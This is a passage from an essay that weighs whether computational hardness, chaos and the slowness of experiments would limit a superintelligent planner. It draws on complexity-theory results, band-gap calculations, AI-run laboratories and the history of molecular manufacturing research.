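| n³ | Ordinary multiplication of n × n tables of numbers | 100 times larger |
| n⁷ | A standard method for accurate chemistry | 7 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | Trying every setting of n switches | 20 switches more |

Step 3 is right about the last row, because an agent that can only try every combination gains almost nothing from better hardware. The gains in the other rows are harder to call slight. A molecule seven times as large, for example, could be a whole drug rather than a fragment of one.

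Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, the parts of speed that don't depend on the size of the problem. Gwern points out that careful programming and specialised chips can make programs several orders of magnitude faster, and that a powerful agent can obtain more computers. Sometimes the constants matter more than the growth rate. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis, who said that for every polynomial-time algorithm there was an exponential one he would rather run.

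A better method matters more than either, because it moves the planner to a different row. Researchers handled 1.9 million cities largely by no longer requiring a perfect tour. No amount of extra hardware would have made brute force work for that many cities.

In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson observes that robots would not need to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity. The same theorems limit people, so robots would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks computational hardness would keep AI at the human level, but it doesn't answer the more modest objection that some goals are out of reach for both humans and AI.

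### Where hardness holds

Keith Adams, an engineer who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, thinks people who worry about AI have been using the wrong concept. He argues in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence or test for it, while hardness has an exact definition that applies to any machine, however clever. He objects that discussions of superintelligence tend to grant it godlike powers of computation before asking whether it could act in the physical world. In his view, there are "no gods, even in the pure land of bits", and an AI would run into hard problems everywhere, as people do. Engineers could also build barriers out of such problems on purpose, as they do in cryptography.

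Cryptography is the best example for the view that engineering problems are too hard to compute. Much internet security has relied on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Despite decades of work, mathematicians and intelligence agencies have found no practical way to do this on an ordinary computer when each prime has 300 digits. An approximate answer is useless, and an attacker can't choose an easier number.

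Some random problems are also hard to solve. A random 3-SAT formula with about 4.27 brackets for every letter has a roughly even chance of having a solution. With a few thousand letters, standard solvers can't prove that such a formula has no solution, although they can handle formulas with millions of letters that come from a chip design. The random formula is harder because it has no structure for the solvers to exploit.

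Adams's own list of hard problems is less convincing. The three problems are finding the shortest round trip, deciding whether a formula can be satisfied, and packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. All are NP-hard, but people routinely solve large cases of the first two, and a fast method can pack the bag to within 1% of the best value, or any other chosen margin. NP-hardness is also too weak a guarantee for a barrier, because a problem can be NP-hard due to a few rare instances, while a cipher has to be hard to break for nearly every key. Nobody has shown that P ≠ NP would imply that secure ciphers exist. Adams calls complexity theory "an incredibly strong mathematical edifice", but the security of everyday ciphers rests on unproved conjectures and a long history of failed attacks.

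Attackers can also bypass encryption instead of breaking it. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post, tapped private cables and obtained keys by legal orders, with little need for a breakthrough in mathematics. People have also begun to use AI to look for weaknesses in the mathematics. In July 2026 Anthropic reported finding cryptographic weaknesses with its model Claude, after spending $100,000 on the search (Willison 2026, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). Well-made encryption still limits a planner, which would have to steal the key to read a rival's messages because thinking harder would not be enough.

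A newer theorem adds somewhat to the case for hardness. It concerns the closest vector problem, which starts with a regular grid of points in many dimensions and asks which one is nearest to a given point off the grid. Cryptographers use related problems to build ciphers that should survive quantum computers. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the problem is NP-hard in the worst case even if the answer may be off by a factor that grows as a power of the number of dimensions. Zvi lists the result in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

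### Complexity theory at the end of 2026

Adams wrote before the autumn of 2026, when AI systems settled several of the field's main conjectures within two months. One of these conjectures, which theorists had long relied on, turned out to be false.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. It states that for some fixed number c above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for formulas with n letters. Researchers in fields from computational biology to database management drew conclusions from it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI published a computer-checked disproof on 26 October, announcing it in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic soon published its own. Genewein and colleagues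 still describe both as candidate disproofs, but two other researchers have since posted simpler disproofs.

OpenAI's algorithm takes about

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for any fixed c it eventually falls below cn. The important word is "eventually". Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the details of the algorithm that it does nothing except try every possibility until the formula has at least 2^131071 letters and brackets. That number has more than 39,000 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. On every formula that any computer could store, the new algorithm is brute force.

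Even in theory, the algorithm doesn't help with every NP-hard problem. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the best exact methods for finding the shortest round trip through n cities still take about 2ⁿ steps, because converting the problem to 3-SAT adds too many variables. A simple conversion uses one variable for each combination of a city and a position in the tour, so 1,000 cities need a million variables. A method that takes slightly fewer than 2^1,000,000 steps is no use when an existing one takes 2^1,000. The post adds that the results theorists derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but they no longer have a proof.

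Other results from that autumn set limits on computation. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the entries of an n × n table of numbers. Both take every possible choice of one entry from each row and column, multiply the chosen entries together, and combine the products. The permanent adds them all without changing signs, while the determinant gives half of them a minus sign, which allows a fast shortcut. The theorem shows that no method built from addition and multiplication can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

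However, the proven minimum is very low. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives Anthropic's bound as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), where Ω leaves a constant unspecified. If that constant were 1, a table with 1,000 rows would need at least about half a million steps, which is fewer than its million entries. The best known method takes around 2^1,000 steps.

In October OpenAI published a method for multiplying two n × n tables in time that grows as n^2.25, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. On 24 November it proved that no method can improve on that rate. Such multiplication is most of the computation in running an AI, but Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* quotes a summary of the October results saying that nobody had yet found a case where the method is faster in practice.

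These results should make everyone more careful with unproved beliefs about hardness. Most researchers had assumed that 3-SAT was harder than it is, and many had underestimated the difficulty of multiplying tables. They were confident that the exponent for that problem would turn out to be 2, as Aaronson recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026).

Only one of the autumn's major results, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, concerns typical cases. An AI proved it in November, and it rules out huge quantum speedups for computing a yes-or-no property of a very long string of random bits. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that most experts didn't expect such speedups to exist and that the result doesn't change how people build quantum computers.

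None of this settles whether P equals NP, but Root.cz reports that Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away. Such a proof would be a major mathematical result but would hardly affect engineers, who already work as if P ≠ NP. A proof that P equals NP would matter a great deal if it came with a practical algorithm. An algorithm that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would be useless even for ten cities, because no computer could perform 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

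### Can a theorem show what AI will never do?

Genewein and colleagues think negative theorems may be "somewhat vacuous in practice". They accept that a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because it would have to search far too many positions, but it could still play extremely well with rules of thumb. To show that an AI can't do something useful, theorists would need a problem that is hard to solve exactly and also has no good approximate solution. Genewein and colleagues say far less is known about such problems than about exact solutions.

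They also doubt that theory can predict how well approximations will work. For many problems, working out how good an approximation can be, and how much computing it needs, may be as hard as finding the approximation and running it. In the most general setting, no algorithm can work this out. They give the example of lossy data compression, where there is no general shortcut to trying every program of a given length to find out how well one can summarise a file. They conclude that researchers should predict what AI can do mainly by measuring it, with theory in support.

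The Unique Games theorem and the closest vector result are the kind of theorem they ask for, so the gap is smaller than it was. But both concern worst cases, and neither is about a task an engineer would recognise. Equally, if nobody can say in advance how good an approximation will be, nobody can promise that a good one exists for a self-copying factory or a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Success with tours, chips and proteins makes good approximations more likely, but in those problems researchers could check their answers easily or had a lot of data.

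To use computational hardness against premise 4, a critic would have to name a physical goal for which rough answers are useless, typical cases are hard, and the planner can't switch to an easier design. Breaking a good cipher without stealing the key meets all three conditions. No theorem shows that building a bridge, a power station or a solar factory meets any of them.

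## How far can calculation replace experiment?

No theorem shows that a solar factory is too hard to design. But if the calculations a planner needs are too slow or too inaccurate, it will have to build things and measure them. In 2023, titotal, the physicist who doubts the claims about nanotechnology, gave an example from computational physics.

### Calculating a band gap

Electrons in a semiconductor can't have energies within a certain range, called the band gap. The size of the gap determines the colour of an LED and which part of sunlight a solar cell can absorb. titotal asks how long a computer would take to predict the gap of any material to within 1%, given only its chemical makeup and the arrangement of its atoms.

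In principle, Schrödinger's equation gives the answer. Its solution is a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the repeating unit of table salt, have 28 electrons. On a coarse grid of 10 × 10 × 10 points, each electron can be at any of 1,000 points, so there are 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, arrangements, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Electrons are interchangeable, so most of the wavefunction's numbers repeat one another, but around 10⁶² would remain, nearly a trillion for every atom in the Earth.

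Density functional theory (DFT) needs only 1,000 numbers on the same grid, one for the density at each point, but it relies on approximate formulas for the part of the energy that comes from electrons avoiding one another. The simplest approximation, LDA, treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform soup. A more accurate method, GW, also calculates how the other electrons weaken the pull or push of each charge. The running time of LDA grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and that of GW with the fourth power. titotal's rough estimates for a 128-core machine assume that LDA takes a minute for 100 electrons, and they count only the outer electrons:

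| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A machine a million times faster could finish the longest of these calculations in a week, but it would get the same answer, which might be wrong. LDA often underestimates the band gap by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison that titotal cites, a fast version of GW was off by 20% or more for some materials. The full version was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. An 8% error is enough to turn a green LED yellow. titotal concludes that no known method can guarantee 1% accuracy in a practical time, and that nobody can be sure a superintelligence would find one.

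Materials scientists use a rough calculation to discard most of several thousand candidates, then a more accurate one to discard most of the rest. They still have to make the last few in a laboratory and measure them. This works even if the calculations are wrong about some candidates, because the scientists need only one good material.

### Better approximations since 2023

titotal allowed that machine learning might improve the approximation inside DFT, and for molecules it has. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, describe Skala, a neural network from Microsoft that supplies the missing part of the energy. It learned from about 400,000 energy differences, most of them from slow and very accurate calculations that Microsoft ran for the purpose.

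On a standard collection of 55 chemistry tests, Skala's weighted average error is 2.80 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), compared with 3.23 for the best widely used method from a class called hybrids. Hybrids also need more computation, because their running time grows with at least the fourth power of the number of electrons, while Skala's grows with the cube, as LDA's does. Chemists usually aim for errors below 1 kcal/mol, because at room temperature an error of that size in an energy barrier changes the predicted speed of a reaction about fivefold. Skala reaches this target for the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, with an average error of 0.92 kcal/mol on 183 molecules of the kind it trained on. The average rises to 1.23 kcal/mol when the test includes 17 molecules with more complicated electron behaviour.

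These tests all concern molecules, so they don't show how well Skala would predict the band gap of a crystal. One of them tests for self-interaction error, in which the approximation makes an electron repel itself. Skala is off by 12.7 kcal/mol on that test, and three of the four hybrids in the comparison do better. This calls for caution about band gaps, because self-interaction error is one of the main reasons why methods that need little computation underestimate them.

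Force fields predict the forces on atoms directly from their positions, without modelling the electrons, which makes them far faster than DFT. In 2024 Meta trained force fields on more than 110 million DFT calculations for inorganic materials. The best ones predicted the energy released in forming a crystal to within about 0.02 electronvolts per atom, or 0.5 kcal/mol. However, this measures agreement with DFT, which may itself disagree with experiment, and Luise and colleagues point out that force fields trained on DFT inherit its errors.

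Quantum computers could avoid the storage problem, since about 300 error-free quantum bits (qubits) could hold the whole wavefunction of the salt example. In an early demonstration in 2020, Google used up to 12 qubits to calculate the energies of short chains of hydrogen atoms and, after correcting for noise, got some of them to within about 1 kcal/mol. Google had chosen a simplified problem that an ordinary laptop can solve, so it could check the answers. Even large quantum computers probably can't handle every material, because of the hardness theorem about electrons.

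AI can also run these calculations. *AutoDFT* (2026) describes agents that set up DFT calculations, monitor them and repair the ones that go wrong. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agents completed 91.2% of the test tasks, compared with 76.5% without monitoring and repair. This saves scientists a lot of time but doesn't make DFT itself more accurate.

### Facts that calculation can't supply

Even an exact solution of Schrödinger's equation for pure silicon would not give the band gap of a particular block, because the gap also depends on the block's temperature, impurities and pressure, and on whether its atoms form a regular crystal. titotal gives a starker example, in which an AI has to guess a password and learns that it is the name of the user's first cat. Studying the user's personality will hardly help if the family adopted the cat from a stranger who had already named it.

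In *The Existential Theory of Research*, Majumdar (2026) uses a mathematical model of discovery to separate missing facts from missing computing power. If two explanations would produce exactly the same measurements, no algorithm can tell which is true, however long it runs. If the measurements fit only one explanation, finding it may still take too much computing, but a better algorithm could help. So an AI that is stuck needs to know whether to keep computing or take new measurements.

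### What an extra digit buys

In chaotic systems, small measurement errors grow exponentially, which limits how far ahead calculation can predict. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of weather forecasts, which after about ten days are worse than guesses from historical averages. The useful range of a forecast grows only slowly as measurements become more precise.

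AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* analyzes a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm. Suppose the ball is a tiny distance d to one side of its intended path.

1. It hits the disk at a slightly different place, where the surface is tilted by an extra angle of at least d/R.
2. A bounce doubles this difference, so the ball leaves in a direction that is wrong by at least 2d/R.
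3. By the time it has crossed the gap, it is off course by at least 2Ld/R, which is 5d.

After n bounces, the error is at least d × 5ⁿ. The prediction becomes useless when the error reaches about 2 cm, because a ball aimed at the middle of a disk might miss it. If the starting error d is 0.1 millimetres, that happens after 3.3 bounces. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast to 7.6 bounces, and measuring it a million times more precisely, to about the width of an atom, extends it to 11.9. Each extra decimal digit adds about 1.4 bounces. Quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from going much further, so AI Impacts concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces.

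Heninger and Johnson note that people can often forecast averages and frequencies in chaotic systems even when they can't predict individual events, and that a superintelligence might be better at this. In some chaotic systems, though, the averages also drift unpredictably.

Commenters on a forum copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball* object that a player doesn't need to predict the ball's path for long. Professionals catch the ball with a flipper, aim it at a ramp and avoid the chaotic parts of the table, and according to one commenter they can keep it in play for days. Frequent measurement also stops errors from building up. If a machine located the ball to within 0.1 millimetres after every bounce and nudged it back on course, the error would grow only to about half a millimetre before the next correction. The commenters also cite fusion reactors, where fast but not very sophisticated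 control systems hold a chaotic plasma in place.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos would equally show that humans can't plan. A reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggests that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. These replies seem right about most engineering, where the designer can add sensors and brakes. They work less well when the planner can't intervene often, for example if it needs to know months ahead whether a storm will hit a construction site. It would then do better to build something that can survive the storm.

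### Waiting for results

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, calls the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He argues in The Technium's *Thinkism* that nobody could discover how the human body works just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Simulations can run faster than life, but scientists have to check them against real cells, which don't speed up.

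In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that people should ask what else is in short supply when intelligence is plentiful. He lists five things that could hold back even a very capable AI: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, unpredictable systems, human constraints such as the rules for clinical trials, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.

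Delays add up when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. A project with ten such experiments, each taking three months and followed by a month of thinking, would take 40 months. A planner that thinks instantly would still need 30. Extra laboratories would help only if they reduced the number of experiments that must be done in sequence. Amodei accepts that a project such as curing cancer may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten.

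Amodei nevertheless expects AI to get round many of these obstacles in time, for instance by developing cell cultures that can replace slow animal experiments. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One piece of evidence is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a gene-editing tool. This is a good example, but it doesn't show that a lack of ideas caused the whole delay, because biologists also needed experiments during those years to find out what CRISPR does in bacteria.

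A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident these bottlenecks are unavoidable, because AI could put more intellectual work into a problem than civilisation has ever put into one. The doubt is fair, but it is equally hard to be confident that the bottlenecks can be avoided.

### Learning more from less

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) suggests that a good reasoner doesn't need a lot of data. In the story, one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, and stars begin to flash one bit per second. After seven weeks people have received 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte, which turn out to be one picture of another universe. Another picture arrives every ten years. By the fifth, people have worked out enough of that universe's physics to predict the picture almost exactly.

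Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame. In theory, one bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Yudkowsky says even the people in the story come nowhere near this limit.

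The story is persuasive about thinking of theories, but less so about choosing between them. Newton's and Einstein's theories disagree about the apple's fall by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. Yudkowsky says only that the reasoner would be considering relativity. It would need a better instrument to confirm it. The theoretical limit also assumes Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run. An AI can look up the known laws of physics anyway, as titotal remarks. Engineers are more likely to lack facts about a particular alloy or cell, which a film of an apple doesn't contain.

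A few well-chosen experiments can replace many poorly chosen ones, which is a more practical version of Yudkowsky's point. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 chemicals kills a type of cell. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 experiments on average. A better method is to number the chemicals from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary and prepare ten dishes of cells. The first dish gets every chemical whose first digit is 1, the second gets every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on. The cells die only in the dishes that match the 1s in the poison's number, so the ten results together identify the poison. All ten dishes can run at once, so the method takes a single round of testing.

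This saving depends on knowing that there is only one poison and that the chemicals don't affect one another. Two poisons would produce a misleading number. More generally, Majumdar uses a result that finding k causes among N candidates takes a number of measurements roughly proportional to k log(N/k), provided the researcher describes the problem in the right terms. If the terms are wrong, everything can seem to matter even when there are only a few simple causes, and the researcher needs more measurements. Better thinking can therefore reduce the need for experiments even when it can't eliminate it.

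AI has already helped researchers choose which experiments to run. In one case from *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), researchers gave GPT-5 Pro their data on immune cells. Within minutes it proposed an explanation they had missed despite their expertise, and suggested experiments to test it against the alternatives. It also correctly predicted that briefly exposing engineered immune cells to a sugar-like compound would make them better at killing their targets. The researchers estimated that its advice could prevent many months of unnecessary testing, but they did not measure the time saved.

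Safety margins are another substitute for experiments. If a device needs a band gap of at least 3 electronvolts and the calculation may be 11% too high, an engineer can choose a material with a predicted gap of 3.4. A margin doesn't help an LED designer who needs one exact colour, and it doesn't protect against a kind of failure that nobody thought of. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State allowed for the steady push of winds much stronger than the one that destroyed it in 1940, but not for the twisting that the wind set off.

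### Laboratories run by AI

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes repeated rounds of experiment as the bottleneck in much of life science. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried to speed them up by connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston. The task was to make a protein cheaply, using the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living bacteria.

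Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe experiments in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a glowing green protein. Robots prepared the mixtures in plastic plates, with 78 mixtures to a plate and four copies of each, left them for about 20 hours and measured how much protein they had made. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round. Six rounds over six months covered 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures. (R&D World puts the number of experiments at 36,000.) The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

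It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5, because the researchers also changed other things. In the first round, they altered some of the chemical stocks because copies of the same mixture were giving very different results. Before the fourth round, they improved the bacterial extract, changed the DNA design, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. Costs fell and yields rose sharply in that round, but nobody can separate the effects of these changes. The result also covers only one protein, a standard one for such tests.

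If all the plates in each round had gone through their 20-hour reactions at the same time, the six rounds would have needed five days of reaction time, about 3% of the project's six months. Most of the time must have gone on preparing materials, sharing machines and other steps between reactions. More robots and better organisation could therefore have made the project much faster without speeding up the reactions.

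Automated laboratories can also produce wrong results quickly. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their automated A-Lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that none of the compounds was new. They argued that the A-Lab's software had misidentified most of them and that chemists already knew the rest. The A-Lab's leaders defended its ability to make the compounds but conceded that a human expert could have analysed the data better.

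Most of these laboratories can run only the procedures that engineers built them for, though some cover a wide range. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) describes one in Shanghai that can synthesise, copy and sequence DNA for several users. But adding a new kind of experiment usually takes specialists a long time. In *Self-Building Labs* (2026), Bai, Zhao and colleagues gave this job to AI agents. The agents build a simulated copy of the laboratory from photographs, plan the robot's movements in it, and then refine them on the real equipment using cameras and force sensors.

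In the main test, the agents made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow, in 96 small wells with different acidities and proportions of ingredients. This took 236 liquid-handling commands and 19 robot steps. A person supplied information about the laboratory at the start and approved the plan. After eight hours, the brightest wells were among the least acidic. The chemistry was familiar and the agents ran only one round, so the experiment is better evidence that AI can set up a laboratory than that it can make discoveries there.

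Robots help much less when the process being tested is slow. Makers of solar panels can't wait 25 years to see whether a panel lasts, so they keep it hot and damp for 1,000 hours and look for damage. Some panels pass this test and still fail early outdoors. A self-copying solar factory might have a fault that gets worse with each copy and becomes serious only in the tenth generation. If each copy takes a month to build, a planner that hadn't predicted the fault would take ten months to discover it. The planner could start filling the desert anyway and repair faults as it found them. That approach would be less suitable for a new drug, because long-term side effects might not appear until thousands of people had taken it.

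## What does the attempt to build molecular machines show?

Defenders of the argument often cite molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build large objects out of individual molecules, as an example of what a planner could achieve. It is a good test case because theorists designed such machines in detail long before anyone could try to build one, and the designs can now be compared with laboratory results.

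### Drexler's factories

The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the proposal most fully in *Nanosystems* (1992). In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a machine holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot. In his proposed factory, small devices would make small parts this way, and larger devices would join them into bigger ones. Computers would control the work, and conveyors would move the materials. Like von Neumann's constructor, the factory could build a copy of itself.

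According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by the nanotechnology theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, Drexler's factory would take in a solution of small organic molecules and produce an object weighing about 1 kilogram in about an hour. It would be this fast because its parts are small. If the tip of a robot arm moves at one metre per second whatever the arm's length, an arm a metre long can make roughly one movement a second, and an arm a million times shorter can make a million. Each arm handles parts in proportion to its own size, so a kilogram of tiny arms processes a million times as much material per second as a kilogram of large ones.

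The arithmetic is consistent. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. With devices that each place a million atoms a second, placing them all in an hour would take about 14 million billion devices. If each device were a tenth of a micrometre across, they would all fit in a tablespoon.

They would also have to be extremely reliable. The simplest assembler Drexler described has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms. Freitas and Merkle report that it could tolerate one mistake in 10⁸ operations, and that Drexler expected mature systems to make only one in 10¹⁵.

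### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that such assemblers were impossible. A reaction depends on all the nearby atoms, so Smalley thought an assembler would need a finger to control each one. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would not all fit (the "fat fingers" problem). An atom would also tend to stay bonded to the finger holding it (the "sticky fingers" problem).

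*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters in which the two men debated this. Drexler answered that nobody had proposed such fingers. Atoms in a reacting molecule stay attached to their neighbours, so a machine has to position only the molecule. Enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that make proteins) do precise chemistry without fingers.

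Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water and so can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that the factories would contain no enzymes. He argued that holding molecules in place would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart, and that if a reaction still went wrong, a designer could choose a different one. In his last letter, Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces a reaction other than the intended one, and that the reactions that work reliably would make "a very, very short list".

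Smalley was wrong about water, because chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in almost dry organic solvents. The short list is a better objection, and no argument could settle it without experiments. A committee of the US National Academies reached a similar view in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). *A Matter of Size* says that the reliability of such systems is very difficult to predict and recommends experiments to check the theory, in a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

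### Ten months on diamond

Freitas and Merkle had already started the Nanofactory Collaboration, a project to build a factory. They chose diamond and similar carbon structures because few other materials seemed strong enough. According to titotal's review, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the collaboration planned to place atoms on diamond, then build complex structures, then do this in many places at once, and finally build a factory. It expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

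Nearly everyone involved worked on theory. titotal examines one typical paper about a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool has to bond to the pair and then break that bond at the right moment, which titotal compares to laying bricks by gluing a hand to each brick and ripping the hand away. In the paper's simulations, the best version of the tool failed four times out of five, pulling the pair away with it. In a later paper's more advanced simulation, the same tool succeeded every time. titotal doubts this result, and nobody had a measurement that could show which simulation was right.

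Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team. He had criticised the idea in 2004 before agreeing to test it. Moriarty told titotal that the team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images. The microscope scans the surface with a very fine tip. On silicon, a researcher can repair a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, restore it and move it back. Clean diamond surfaces were also much harder to prepare than silicon ones. The team switched to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch, but never placed a carbon atom on diamond.

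titotal concluded in 2023 that the research was "fairly dead", and guessed that at the current rate factories of Drexler's kind were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Anyone who saw the difficulty as mainly intellectual should take the diamond episode seriously, because no calculation of the ideal tool would have revealed that the microscope tip was so hard to repair. But a planner that had read widely about surfaces might have begun with silicon, which researchers had been imaging for decades.

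### Could enough thought replace the laboratory?

In an online discussion of titotal's work, the head of a molecular nanotechnology company wrote that, in their experience, experiments rarely match even simulations that take weeks to run. More accurate simulations would be impossibly slow, so researchers need approximations, and they can learn which to trust only by comparing them with measurements. AlphaFold could learn from a large archive of protein structures, but no such archive exists for mechanosynthesis. The commenter expected the work to take years in the laboratory, whether a human or a machine did it.

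One reader replied that slow human progress doesn't show that a problem is beyond a superintelligence. Such an AI might find patterns in existing data that people had missed, prove new simplifications, or use only designs whose behaviour is easy to predict. If several theories fitted the evidence, it could make a plan for each. Another reader imagined 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers thinking for a billion years with limited computing power and almost no experiments, and gave them perhaps a 40% chance of success.

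The commenter thought the scientists would have no chance, and compared their task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. That comparison goes too far, because the equations that govern atoms are known and part of what the scientists lack is computing power. But no calculation supports the 40% figure. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the commenter accepts that AI could develop useful approximations and denies only that it could do so without new experiments.

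### Placing carbon on silicon

A reader of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* pointed out that at least two private companies were still working on the idea. One developer was CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, a sister company of a banknote printer. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by one of the company's researchers, explains that papers on diamond mechanosynthesis stopped in 2011 and patent applications took their place. In 2019 the company began a five-year project with a budget of 220 million Canadian dollars, according to Henderson's *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* (2019). The public share was 40 million, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019).

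Its first experimental paper appeared in August 2025, and in May 2026 the company showed that it could place carbon atoms where it wanted them. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe the method. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp needle over a flat sample. Here the moving part is a silicon chip with a flat end, and the sharp points are molecules standing on the surface below it. Each molecule has three legs, a rigid cage containing a germanium atom, and a pair of carbon atoms on top under a protective iodine atom. The researchers work in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero:

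1. They use a molecule to take an image of the chip, which has a coating of hydrogen, and remove two hydrogen atoms at the chosen spot to leave two reactive silicon atoms.
2. They remove the iodine from the molecule with a voltage, which exposes the carbon pair.
3. They switch the voltage off and bring the chip closer in steps of 0.05 nanometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair, until the carbon bonds to the silicon.
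4. They pull the chip away. The bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the pair stays on the chip.
5. They check the result with a fresh molecule.

The first pair ended up as intended in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. Placing a second pair beside it worked in 97% of attempts. The team also made chains of four carbon atoms by attaching a new pair to one already in place. This worked 92% of the time for the first chain and 84% for a second chain next to it. The largest pattern was an X made of 18 carbon atoms.

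titotal had written that placing even one carbon pair on a surface had proved too hard. That is no longer true on silicon, although CBN Nano's results don't show that anyone can do it on diamond. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay from a group that hopes nanotechnology will one day revive frozen patients, argues that the experiments substantially support Drexler against Smalley. On sticky fingers, it seems right, since the carbon usually let go of the tool. Smalley's short list has fared better. The published operations are removing a hydrogen atom, which worked in 27 of 28 trials, removing a silicon atom, and adding a carbon pair to silicon or to another pair.

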